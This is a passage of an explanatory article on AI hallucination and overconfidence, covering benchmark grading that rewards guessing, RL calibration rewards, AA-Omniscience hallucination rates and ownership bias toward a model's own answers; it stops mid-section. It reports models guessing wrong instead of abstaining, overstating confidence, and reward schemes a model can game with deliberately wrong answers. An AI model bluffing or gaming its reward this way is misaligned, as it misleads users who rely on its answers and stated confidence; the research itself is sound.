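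Earlier versions of the SAT and GRE, two American standardised tests, took off marks for wrong answers in this way. The paper adds a proposal to state the penalty in each question of the benchmarks that developers already care about. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model will score higher under some penalties and a bold one under others. If it is stated, the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and otherwise to abstain. The paper calls this behavioural calibration. Researchers can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model to give its confidence as a number.

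### How influential benchmarks treat "I don't know"

The same paper examined ten benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine of them graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Eight of the ten came from two well-known leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The others were SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from dozens of fields.

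The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its rubric assigns 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. Language-model graders can also reward bluffing further, because they sometimes accept long but incorrect solutions, even in mathematics.

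The survey is small and covers only headline scores. HELM as a whole includes tests on which "I don't know" can be the right answer. One such question is who probably planted a bomb, given that a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene. More importantly, the survey shows how people compare finished models, not how companies train them. Leaderboards plausibly affect model behaviour, but the paper doesn't test this.

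### Errors that begin in pretraining

The paper also makes a separate claim, that pretraining produces false statements even if the training text contains none. The proof compares writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Imagine a mixture in which half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are false ones chosen at random. A language model can sort them if one calls a text valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible false texts. The theorem then states that

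$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the model's error rate at sorting, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid texts. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cut-off and the total probability the training distribution gives them. Pretraining should keep $\delta$ small for the same reason it tends to leave base models calibrated.

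If someone never appears in the training data, the model can't tell their true birthday from the 364 false dates, so it sorts true from false no better than a coin toss. Doubling that 50% error rate gives 100%, so nearly every date it produces will be false. For arbitrary facts like this, the paper also proves that the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because many one-off facts in a sample are a sign that many more facts are missing from it.

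The bound is a minimum, and some errors have other causes. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, yet models often invent references to them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. The definition of a fact matters too. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth beyond the source documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a true one. The newer theorem avoids this by separating valid texts from false ones at the start.

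None of this explains overconfidence, because a base model can name the wrong birthday and still give that date a suitably low probability. The pretraining theorem explains why a model has false answers to give, but the grading argument is needed to explain why it gives them instead of abstaining.

### When the grade is the training signal

RL with verifiable rewards trains the model directly on the grade. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works like PPO but compares each reply's reward with the average reward of several replies to the same question.

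Suppose a model answers a certain question half the time, with a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise says it doesn't know. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, answering earns 0.10 on average and abstaining earns nothing. Training therefore moves the model towards answering until it almost never abstains, even if it learns nothing new about the subject.

The same calculation doesn't predict that the model will claim more certainty, because a right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on how confident a reply is. Any change in stated confidence must be a side effect of the training.

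Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured that side effect and tried to remove it. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and in equal thirds of the data the researchers had removed neither, one or both of the paragraphs that the answer depended on. One copy of the model received the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Another used their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It learned to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, its reward was

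$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score with its sign reversed. Suppose the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right. The expected value of $(q-c)^2$ is $q^2 - 2pq + p$, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q^2 - 2pq + p) = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best confidence to state is the true one. The reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so a model that states its confidence honestly still does best by giving its most likely answer.

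That second property is easy to lose. The table shows an honest model's average reward under four schemes, the last of which uses natural logarithms.

| True chance of being right | Right or wrong only | RLCR | Brier term alone | Right or wrong plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.57 |

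With the Brier term alone, a model can get the best possible reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. The log score has the same problem even alongside a reward for correctness. A model that reports its confidence honestly would score higher with a deliberately wrong answer than with one that is 50% likely to be right. A larger reward for correctness narrows the range of probabilities where this happens, but can't eliminate it, because the log penalty has no upper limit.

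### What the calibration reward changed

The table gives results on standard HotpotQA questions, which include both paragraphs needed to answer them, and averages over six datasets on other subjects. The third row adds a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the ordinary-RL model's answer is right.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
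|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary RL plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary RL worsened calibration on the other datasets, but on HotpotQA its ECE fell because accuracy rose by 23 points while stated confidence had little room to rise. Even so, the model's confidence was no longer useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The model was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions, and its Brier score and ECE were both 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed 100% confidence would produce the same figures, with an AUROC of 0.50.

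The base model already had most of this overconfidence before the training. If it was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was already about 93%. Some of the further rise may also come from how Damani and colleagues asked for the confidence. They prompted the base model to include it in its reply, but for the ordinary-RL model they appended an unfinished sentence about its confidence, which the model completed with a number.

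RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On the other datasets it halved the base model's error, leaving an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy. The model could still give high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question. When the researchers sampled repeatedly and added up its confidence in each distinct answer, the total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on other datasets.

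Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. ECE on mathematics was 0.39 for the base model, 0.26 after ordinary RL and 0.10 after RLCR. The two kinds of training gave almost equal accuracy (72.9% and 72.7%). On five datasets from other fields, ordinary RL raised ECE from 0.45 to 0.49, while RLCR lowered it to 0.25 but was 1.6 points less accurate than ordinary RL. A version that first learned from 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on those datasets fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

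RLCR changed both the reward and the instructions, so the researchers tested their effects separately. Asking the ordinary-RL model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the reward, which is good evidence that the choice of reward can cause or prevent overconfidence in a model's stated confidence scores.

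Grading a model's stated confidence along with its correctness doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence, it scores 0, while an answer with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, scores 0.01 on average. The model therefore still does best by always answering and reporting low confidence when it is unsure. The reported confidence is useful only if someone reads it or a program acts on it.

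### Why stated confidence stays bunched together

A model trained by reinforcement learning learns only from the replies it produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, argue that this undermines rewards like RLCR's, because models rarely state low confidence. They sampled ten replies to each of a set of mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and Olmo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of each model's replies stated a confidence below 0.5, and even the confidence stated for wrong answers was mostly one of a few high values. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a similar result for instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters, which stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

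To see why this slows learning, let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for stating it, and $J$ the model's average reward over all values. If $\eta_i$ is the raw score that the model gives the value before turning scores into probabilities, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

The push towards a better confidence value is weak when the model rarely states that value. Suppose an answer is 30% likely to be right, and the model states 95% confidence 99 times out of 100 and 30% once. Under the Brier term, the push towards 30% is about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. If replies were sampled in groups of 32, the number Damani and colleagues used, about 72% of groups would contain no reply stating 30%, so nothing in them would reinforce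 it.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell during training, but its AUROC did not improve, and the model kept using only a few different confidence values per question. It had learned to lower its usual confidence values, but not which answers should get lower confidence. The trained model was 39.1% less accurate on the MinervaMath mathematics test than on Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. RLCR did have some success at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the final model's AUROC over eight mathematics benchmarks was 0.82, compared with 0.72 before RL.

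Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the RL. The researchers sample 50 replies to each question and give each reply a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the reply's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, its right replies get a target of 0.65 and its wrong replies a target of 0.15, so the average target still matches the success rate of 0.30. They select equal numbers of replies for each target value so the model practises the whole range. The model learns to state the target confidence after every reply, but learns the reasoning only from correct replies, so it doesn't imitate its mistakes.

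The researchers tried this with RLCR and four other methods that reward calibrated confidence. The table gives ECE averaged over eight benchmarks of each kind.

| Method | Mathematics, usual start | Mathematics, after CalibSFT | General questions, usual start | General questions, after CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
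| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.324 | 0.173 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.144 | 0.480 | 0.174 |

The released Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.344 on mathematics and 0.469 on general questions. Ordinary right-or-wrong RL lowered the first to 0.315 and raised the second to 0.515. This newer model therefore shows the same pattern that Damani and colleagues found, with slightly better calibration on the trained subject and worse calibration elsewhere. One of the special rewards, C3RL, also left the model slightly worse calibrated on general questions than before training.

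CalibSFT helped every method, and average accuracy rose slightly. But it gave the models new information about their own success rates as well as a wider range of confidence values. Without any RL, it reached an ECE of 0.142 on mathematics, about as good as RLCR from the usual start, and 0.255 on general questions, which was better than RLCR. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra labels and not from better exploration. Starting RL from a model that spreads its stated confidence widely but at random would help to separate the two effects. CalibSFT alone also lowered AUROC on general questions from 0.66 to 0.61, so its better average confidence there didn't help to identify wrong answers.

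### Whether different scoring would be enough

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the penalty would reward developers for reducing errors. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and four leading models from late 2025. As an example safeguard, they had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Each cell shows the score without the safeguard, then the score with it.

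| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

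The safeguard makes every model look worse on ordinary accuracy (first column) and better in every other column. The small gains in the second column are weaker evidence than they seem. With no penalty, the researchers used a different safeguard that picks the better of two replies and never abstains, so those gains come from a second attempt rather than from admitting ignorance.

The table also shows that these models could adjust when told the scoring rules. Stating a penalty of 1 for errors raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 without any safeguard. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question made clear that errors carried no penalty, so it had been withholding some correct guesses. This doesn't fit the paper's claim that language models are "always in exam mode".

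With stated penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered. A model with accurate confidence that followed the rule could not average less than zero, because it would abstain whenever answering would lose points on average. These models either had inaccurate confidence or didn't apply the rule properly. Stating the penalty is therefore not enough if a model's confidence is wrong.

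The experiment shows that developers who judged their models by the new scores would have a reason to adopt the safeguard. It doesn't show that new scoring rules would produce better models, because it involved no retraining. Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model might learn to be careful in tests that mention one and continue to guess elsewhere. Better accuracy won't remove the incentive to guess either. OpenAI notes in its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that accuracy can never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable.

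Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also propose publishing a calibration score beside every accuracy score. The two proposals are compatible, and theirs needs no new questions or prompts, since most benchmarks already record whether an answer is right and a model can be asked for its confidence. But the calibration score may have little influence if people still rank models by accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam already reported calibration error in 2025, and it was above 70% for most models.

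Grading also can't be the only cause of overconfidence. Some models became less well calibrated after instruction tuning or DPO, before any program had marked their answers right or wrong. Reward models that favour confident wording would still do so however public benchmarks were scored. Better scoring would give developers one less reason to tolerate guessing, but they would still need to change the training.

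### Replacing an answer and withdrawing it

The guessing argument is about abstention and has different implications for revision. Suppose a model notices a flaw in its answer, which now has only a 5% chance of being right. It can keep the answer, withdraw it and say it doesn't know, or replace it with one that has a 40% chance of being right.

| Choice | Right-or-wrong grading | Penalty of 1 for errors | RLCR with honest confidence |
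|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer | 0.05 | −0.90 | 0.0025 |
| Withdraw it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace it | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.16 |

Right-or-wrong grading discourages withdrawing an answer but strongly rewards replacing a bad answer with a better one. This can help explain why a model doesn't say "I was wrong, and I don't know", but not why GPT-4 stood by its claim that 10733 is not prime. Whether a number is prime is a yes-or-no question, so rejecting the wrong answer would have given GPT-4 the right one and earned full marks.

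The timing of the reward may matter more. A grader that checks only the final answer rewards any correction made before it, which is consistent with the way o1 backtracks while reasoning. It neither rewards nor penalizes noticing a mistake afterwards, and if training stops at the end of one reply, the model gets no practice at reconsidering an answer in a later turn.

RLCR also has the model give its answer first and analyse its uncertainty afterwards. In the HotpotQA prompt, the model is instructed that it "should not suggest ways of fixing the response". If the analysis uncovers a mistake, the model can earn more reward only by stating a lower confidence, so it learns to leave the wrong answer in place and report low confidence in it.

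## How often released models guess when they do not know

Accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, so measuring how often a model guesses requires counting them separately. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports both for two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table follow from the first three.

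| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer given | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |
| Right answers as a share of answers given | 24% | 46% |

Per hundred questions, the older o4-mini gave two more right answers than the newer model, but also 49 more wrong ones. When o4-mini didn't produce the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one (75 times out of 76), while the newer model did so a third of the time (26 out of 78).

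If a right answer earns one point and an error loses $L$ points, o4-mini scores $24 - 75L$ and the newer model scores $22 - 26L$. The scores are equal when $L = 2/49$, or about 0.04, so o4-mini is the better choice only when an error loses almost nothing. The newer model still guessed too much if an error loses as much as a right answer earns ($L = 1$). It was wrong slightly more often than right when it answered, so it scores −4, while never answering would have scored 0.

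### A test that penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of penalty to many models. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares language models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering. The researchers had GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative sources, and used trial runs on leading models to keep the set difficult. For example, models must give the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. They must answer from memory, without web search, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

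Another model then marks each reply. For coal coke, "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong, while a reply that admits not knowing counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of right, partly right, wrong and unattempted answers, the two main measures are

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

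The net score is zero for a model that is right as often as it is wrong, or that never answers. Like the 99% and 33% above, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it left unanswered. With accuracy $A$ and hallucination rate $H$ as fractions, the net score is $100\,[A - H(1 - A)]$, so any two of the three figures determine the third.

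The table shows four of the first results, from November 2025. The last two net scores are calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 guessed more and scored about ten points lower. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but scored higher. According to the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Among models with public weights, accuracy rose with size, but larger models didn't consistently have lower hallucination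 rates.

These rates apply to questions chosen for their difficulty, so they greatly overstate how often an ordinary reply contains an error. The marking is also strict, and one example in the grader's instructions counts "1.5" as wrong because the answer key gives the software version as "1.5.0". Since the prompt asks for the answer alone, a model has little room to hedge. If it replies that it doesn't know but suggests two candidates, the grader records no attempt, even when one of them is right. The test therefore measures whether a model answers flatly or declines, which is only one part of overconfidence.

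### Knowing more and guessing less

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4% each. Carbon led the benchmark when Google launched it in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), although only selected users could access it then.

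Fable 5.2's hallucination rate follows from its other two scores. It was wrong on 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions and failed to give a correct answer on 21%, so its rate was about 57% (rounding allows anything from 51% to 63%). The most accurate model therefore guessed wrongly in more than half of the cases where it didn't give the right answer.

Carbon had a low hallucination rate, but it also gave fewer right answers than Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 held the top three net scores at different effort settings, and the third was 64, so Carbon's net score was no higher than that. With a 4% hallucination rate, which it had at the medium reasoning setting, Carbon can have answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. That is at least 12 or 13 points below Fable 5.2's accuracy. Carbon may not have known the additional answers, or it may have known some and withheld them.

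A company's newer model can also be more accurate than its predecessor yet have a higher hallucination rate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so its net score was unchanged. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 was seven points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%.

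Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published when that model launched, attributed the model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

The scores for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 come from version 1.1 of the test, and the older models' scores come from version 1. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that models had largely mastered and the 600 it had published, added new ones, corrected others and changed the grading model. The new version has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it. Fable 5.2's net score of 67 therefore can't be compared with the 43 that Fable 5.1 got on version 1.

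Removing questions that a model always gets right would lower its accuracy but not change its hallucination rate, which is calculated without counting correct answers. The new and corrected questions could have raised or lowered the hallucination rate. But they are unlikely to explain most of the difference between 88% for Gemini 3 and 4% for Gemini 4, because it is so large.

Fable's scores also include some answers from other Claude models, because Anthropic's default setting reroutes requests that its safety filters flag. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this for Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks across its benchmarks.

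### Why a high rate need not mean reckless answers

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of 57% makes its answers seem less reliable than they are. Of the answers marked right or wrong, 87% were right (79 out of 91). Suppose a second model is also right 87% of the time when it answers, but answers only 20 questions in every 100. It gives 17.4 right answers and 2.6 wrong ones and declines the other 80. Its hallucination rate is 2.6 out of the 82.6 questions it did not answer correctly, or 3%, although a user could trust an answer from either model equally. Because the rate leaves out questions answered correctly, the more a model knows, the fewer questions are counted, and those tend to be the hardest.

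This can produce odd incentives. The company's overall ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, a model with Fable 5.2's scores learns the answer to one it used to decline. Its accuracy rises from 79% to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 12 out of 21 (57%) to 12 out of 20 (60%). The index gains 0.10 points from the first change and loses 0.14 from the second, so the model's score falls slightly even though it answers more questions correctly. The net score doesn't have this flaw. Even so, the index gives some credit for abstaining, while most of the influential benchmarks of 2025 gave none.

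### Answers that were once right

Tests that use short factual questions with fixed answers miss another kind of misplaced confidence. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, draws on a project that asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's staff annotated by hand the replies to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of their five criteria was transparency, which included whether a chatbot communicated its uncertainty.

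Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. These answers were once true, or are true somewhere, so the model may have little basis for treating them as guesses. Giving the rule with its date or the place where it applies would help the user more than declining to answer. The report used only 22 questions, so it is better evidence that these failures occur than of how common they are.

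### What caution costs

OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that under its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, it is better for a model to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong.

The rule gives an order of preference but doesn't say how uncertain a model must be before applying it, and almost any information may be wrong. Having a written rule also didn't ensure the behaviour. Two months later, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on 81% of the AA-Omniscience questions it didn't get right, even though the test's prompt gave it similar advice.

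How cautious a model should be depends on how much an error harms the person asking. The net score adds a point for each right answer and deducts a point for each wrong one, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point, which would lower the threshold to a third. A model that answered everything and was right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0.

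The same calculation can guide a choice between models. If Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 60% of the questions, which is within the limit worked out above, it was wrong on about 1.6% of them, while Fable 5.2 was wrong on 12%. Carbon would then be the better choice when an error does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable 5.2 would be more useful to someone collecting ideas to check later, and Carbon would probably be more useful to someone who will act on the answer without checking it.

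### Caution or calibration

A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it cannot predict which of its answers would be correct. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and its net score of zero would have placed it fourth out of 36 in the first round of AA-Omniscience. No model in that round declined more than 58% of the questions.

Some very small models, however, have very low rates. In the December results, LFM3-1.7B came third, at 8%, just behind the two Gemini models. In earlier results on version 1, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as the lowest, at 1%.

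These models may decline almost everything. It may also be easier for them to recognise what they don't know, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests. A small model that knows no Māori can safely decline every question in the language, whereas a model that knows some has to judge whether it can answer each one. On this view, a larger model has a harder task, and a rise in its hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean that its judgement has got worse.

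The answers a model would have given to the questions it declined would show whether it is well calibrated or only cautious. They should be right much less often than the answers it chose to give if it is well calibrated, but nearly as often if it is only cautious.

The SimpleQA figures allow a rough version of this test. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had answered every question and matched o4-mini's 24% accuracy, the 52 questions in every hundred that it declined would have added only two right answers. That is a success rate of about 4%, compared with 46% on the questions it did answer, which would mean it was good at choosing which questions to decline. However, the two models are different, and if gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored above 24%, it declined more questions that it would have answered correctly than this estimate suggests.

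Kalai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 got more SimpleQA questions right when told that errors carried no penalty, which is more direct evidence that it otherwise withholds some answers.

A tester could do the same with Gemini 4 Carbon by repeating the questions it declined and telling it that a wrong answer carries no penalty. If it then got many of them right, caution would explain much of its 4%. If it got almost none right, it had declined them because it could not answer them.

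## Why the same answer is trusted more when the model gave it

A model's earlier answers stay in the conversation, where the chat template labels them as the assistant's. If, according to the imitation argument, a model treats its own text as an expert's, that label alone should raise its confidence in an answer. Two sets of experiments tested this by keeping an answer's wording fixed and changing whose turn it appeared in. One set measured the model's confidence in the answer, and the other how often the model corrected it.

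### Moving an answer to the user's turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the six open chat models from their comparison of base and chat versions. For each MMLU question, they tested each of the four options as the answer. In one version, the user asked the question, the researchers inserted the option as the assistant's reply, and the user then asked how confident the model was. In the other, a single user message contained the question, the option and the request for confidence. Every model was more confident on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn, on every measure used. The researchers call this ownership bias.

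| Measure | Extra confidence in the assistant's turn | ECE, assistant's turn | ECE, user's turn | ECE, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.096 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.393 |
| Verbal rating | 26.8 points | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.340 |

The gap varied widely between models. On stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the bias too, with gaps of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on the three measures.

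Moving the answer to the user's turn improved calibration without retraining. It closed about half of the gap with the base models on P(True) and most of the gap on stated percentages. Anyone can do the same by opening a new conversation, pasting in the question and the answer, and asking how likely the answer is to be right.

Part of the improvement comes from the experiment's design, though. Three of every four planted answers were wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in all answers improves calibration. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, it added up to 198–315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn and 135–243% when they were in the user's, so the models were still overconfident in the user's turn, but less so. Their confidence also did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones in general, although the gap between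 the two turns was widest for some wrong answers, which the models gave up to 60% confidence as their own and almost none as the user's.

The verbal ratings show the largest effect but are also the least certain. Qwen3 4B's ratings of the user's answers had a Brier score of 0.060, which is surprisingly good for a model that chose the wrong option on 27% of the questions. If it had claimed certainty in each choice, it would have scored 0.135.

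The researchers repeated the test with a single answer instead of four options, using questions on grade-school mathematics, common misconceptions and an open-ended version of MMLU. The ECE was again lower when the answer was in the user's turn, by 0.06 to 0.18 on average, so the bias doesn't depend on the multiple-choice format.

It also runs against sycophancy. A model that mainly deferred to users would have been more confident in the user's answers.

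### When trusting one's own answer is reasonable

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model trusts an answer in its own turn because it would have given a different answer if it had not been confident. That inference can be reasonable. Suppose a model picks the right option on 70% of four-option questions. If the chat template correctly labels who gave each answer, an answer in the model's own turn is right 70% of the time and a random guess is right 25% of the time, so higher confidence in the model's own answer is justified.

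In the experiment, the template marked answers as the model's when the model had not chosen them. The researchers had planted every option, so the answers were right 25% of the time in both positions. The calibration error they measured is therefore probably larger than in ordinary use, where the model really did choose the marked answer.

This defence is limited because a model can still compute its own probability for each option, and the label should add little to that. If it gives option B a probability of 5% and B then appears in its own turn, it has more reason to doubt the label than to believe B.

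Tests with answers the model actually chose give similar results to tests with planted ones. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate every option of a multiple-choice question, choose one, and rate them all again. The models rated their chosen option higher the second time. Models also rated their own incorrect code more favourably when it appeared in an earlier assistant turn than when a user presented it, and the difference was largest for code the rating model had actually written.

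In the ownership prompts, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the wording changed along with the turn. The work by Khullar and colleagues helps address this flaw. When they told models explicitly who had written a piece of code, the ratings barely changed, and the position of the text in the conversation mattered much more.

### When the effect appears in training

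The ownership experiment moved answers between turns only for chat models, so it can't show whether base models have the same bias. In a related comparison, *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is low when a model is nearly sure of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. Llama 3.1 70B read replies that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts. The replies appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or without a template.

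The chat model's entropy was lower on its own text than on other models' text, and lower still when the text was in the assistant's turn. The base model showed no special response to the chat model's text, and the format affected it only modestly, so both effects come from post-training.

In the open checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B, the base model didn't distinguish its own text from other text. After supervised fine-tuning, it predicted the next word more confidently when reading its own text, but only in the assistant's turn. DPO extended the effect to the other two formats, and RL with verifiable rewards strengthened it. This fits the imitation account, which predicts that a model should start to treat the assistant's text differently before it is trained on comparisons between replies. The evidence is indirect, because predicting the next word confidently is different from believing that a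 claim is true.

These results also suggest that tests using planted answers may understate the bias, because genuine authorship has its own effect and a planted answer is only labelled as the model's. Models also sometimes notice the planting. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, recognised 9% to 35% of planted passages that contradicted its preferences and never disowned text it had written.

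### The same error in two places

Higher confidence in an answer need not stop a model from correcting it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested correction directly by planting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and then letting the model continue. The errors came in three sets:

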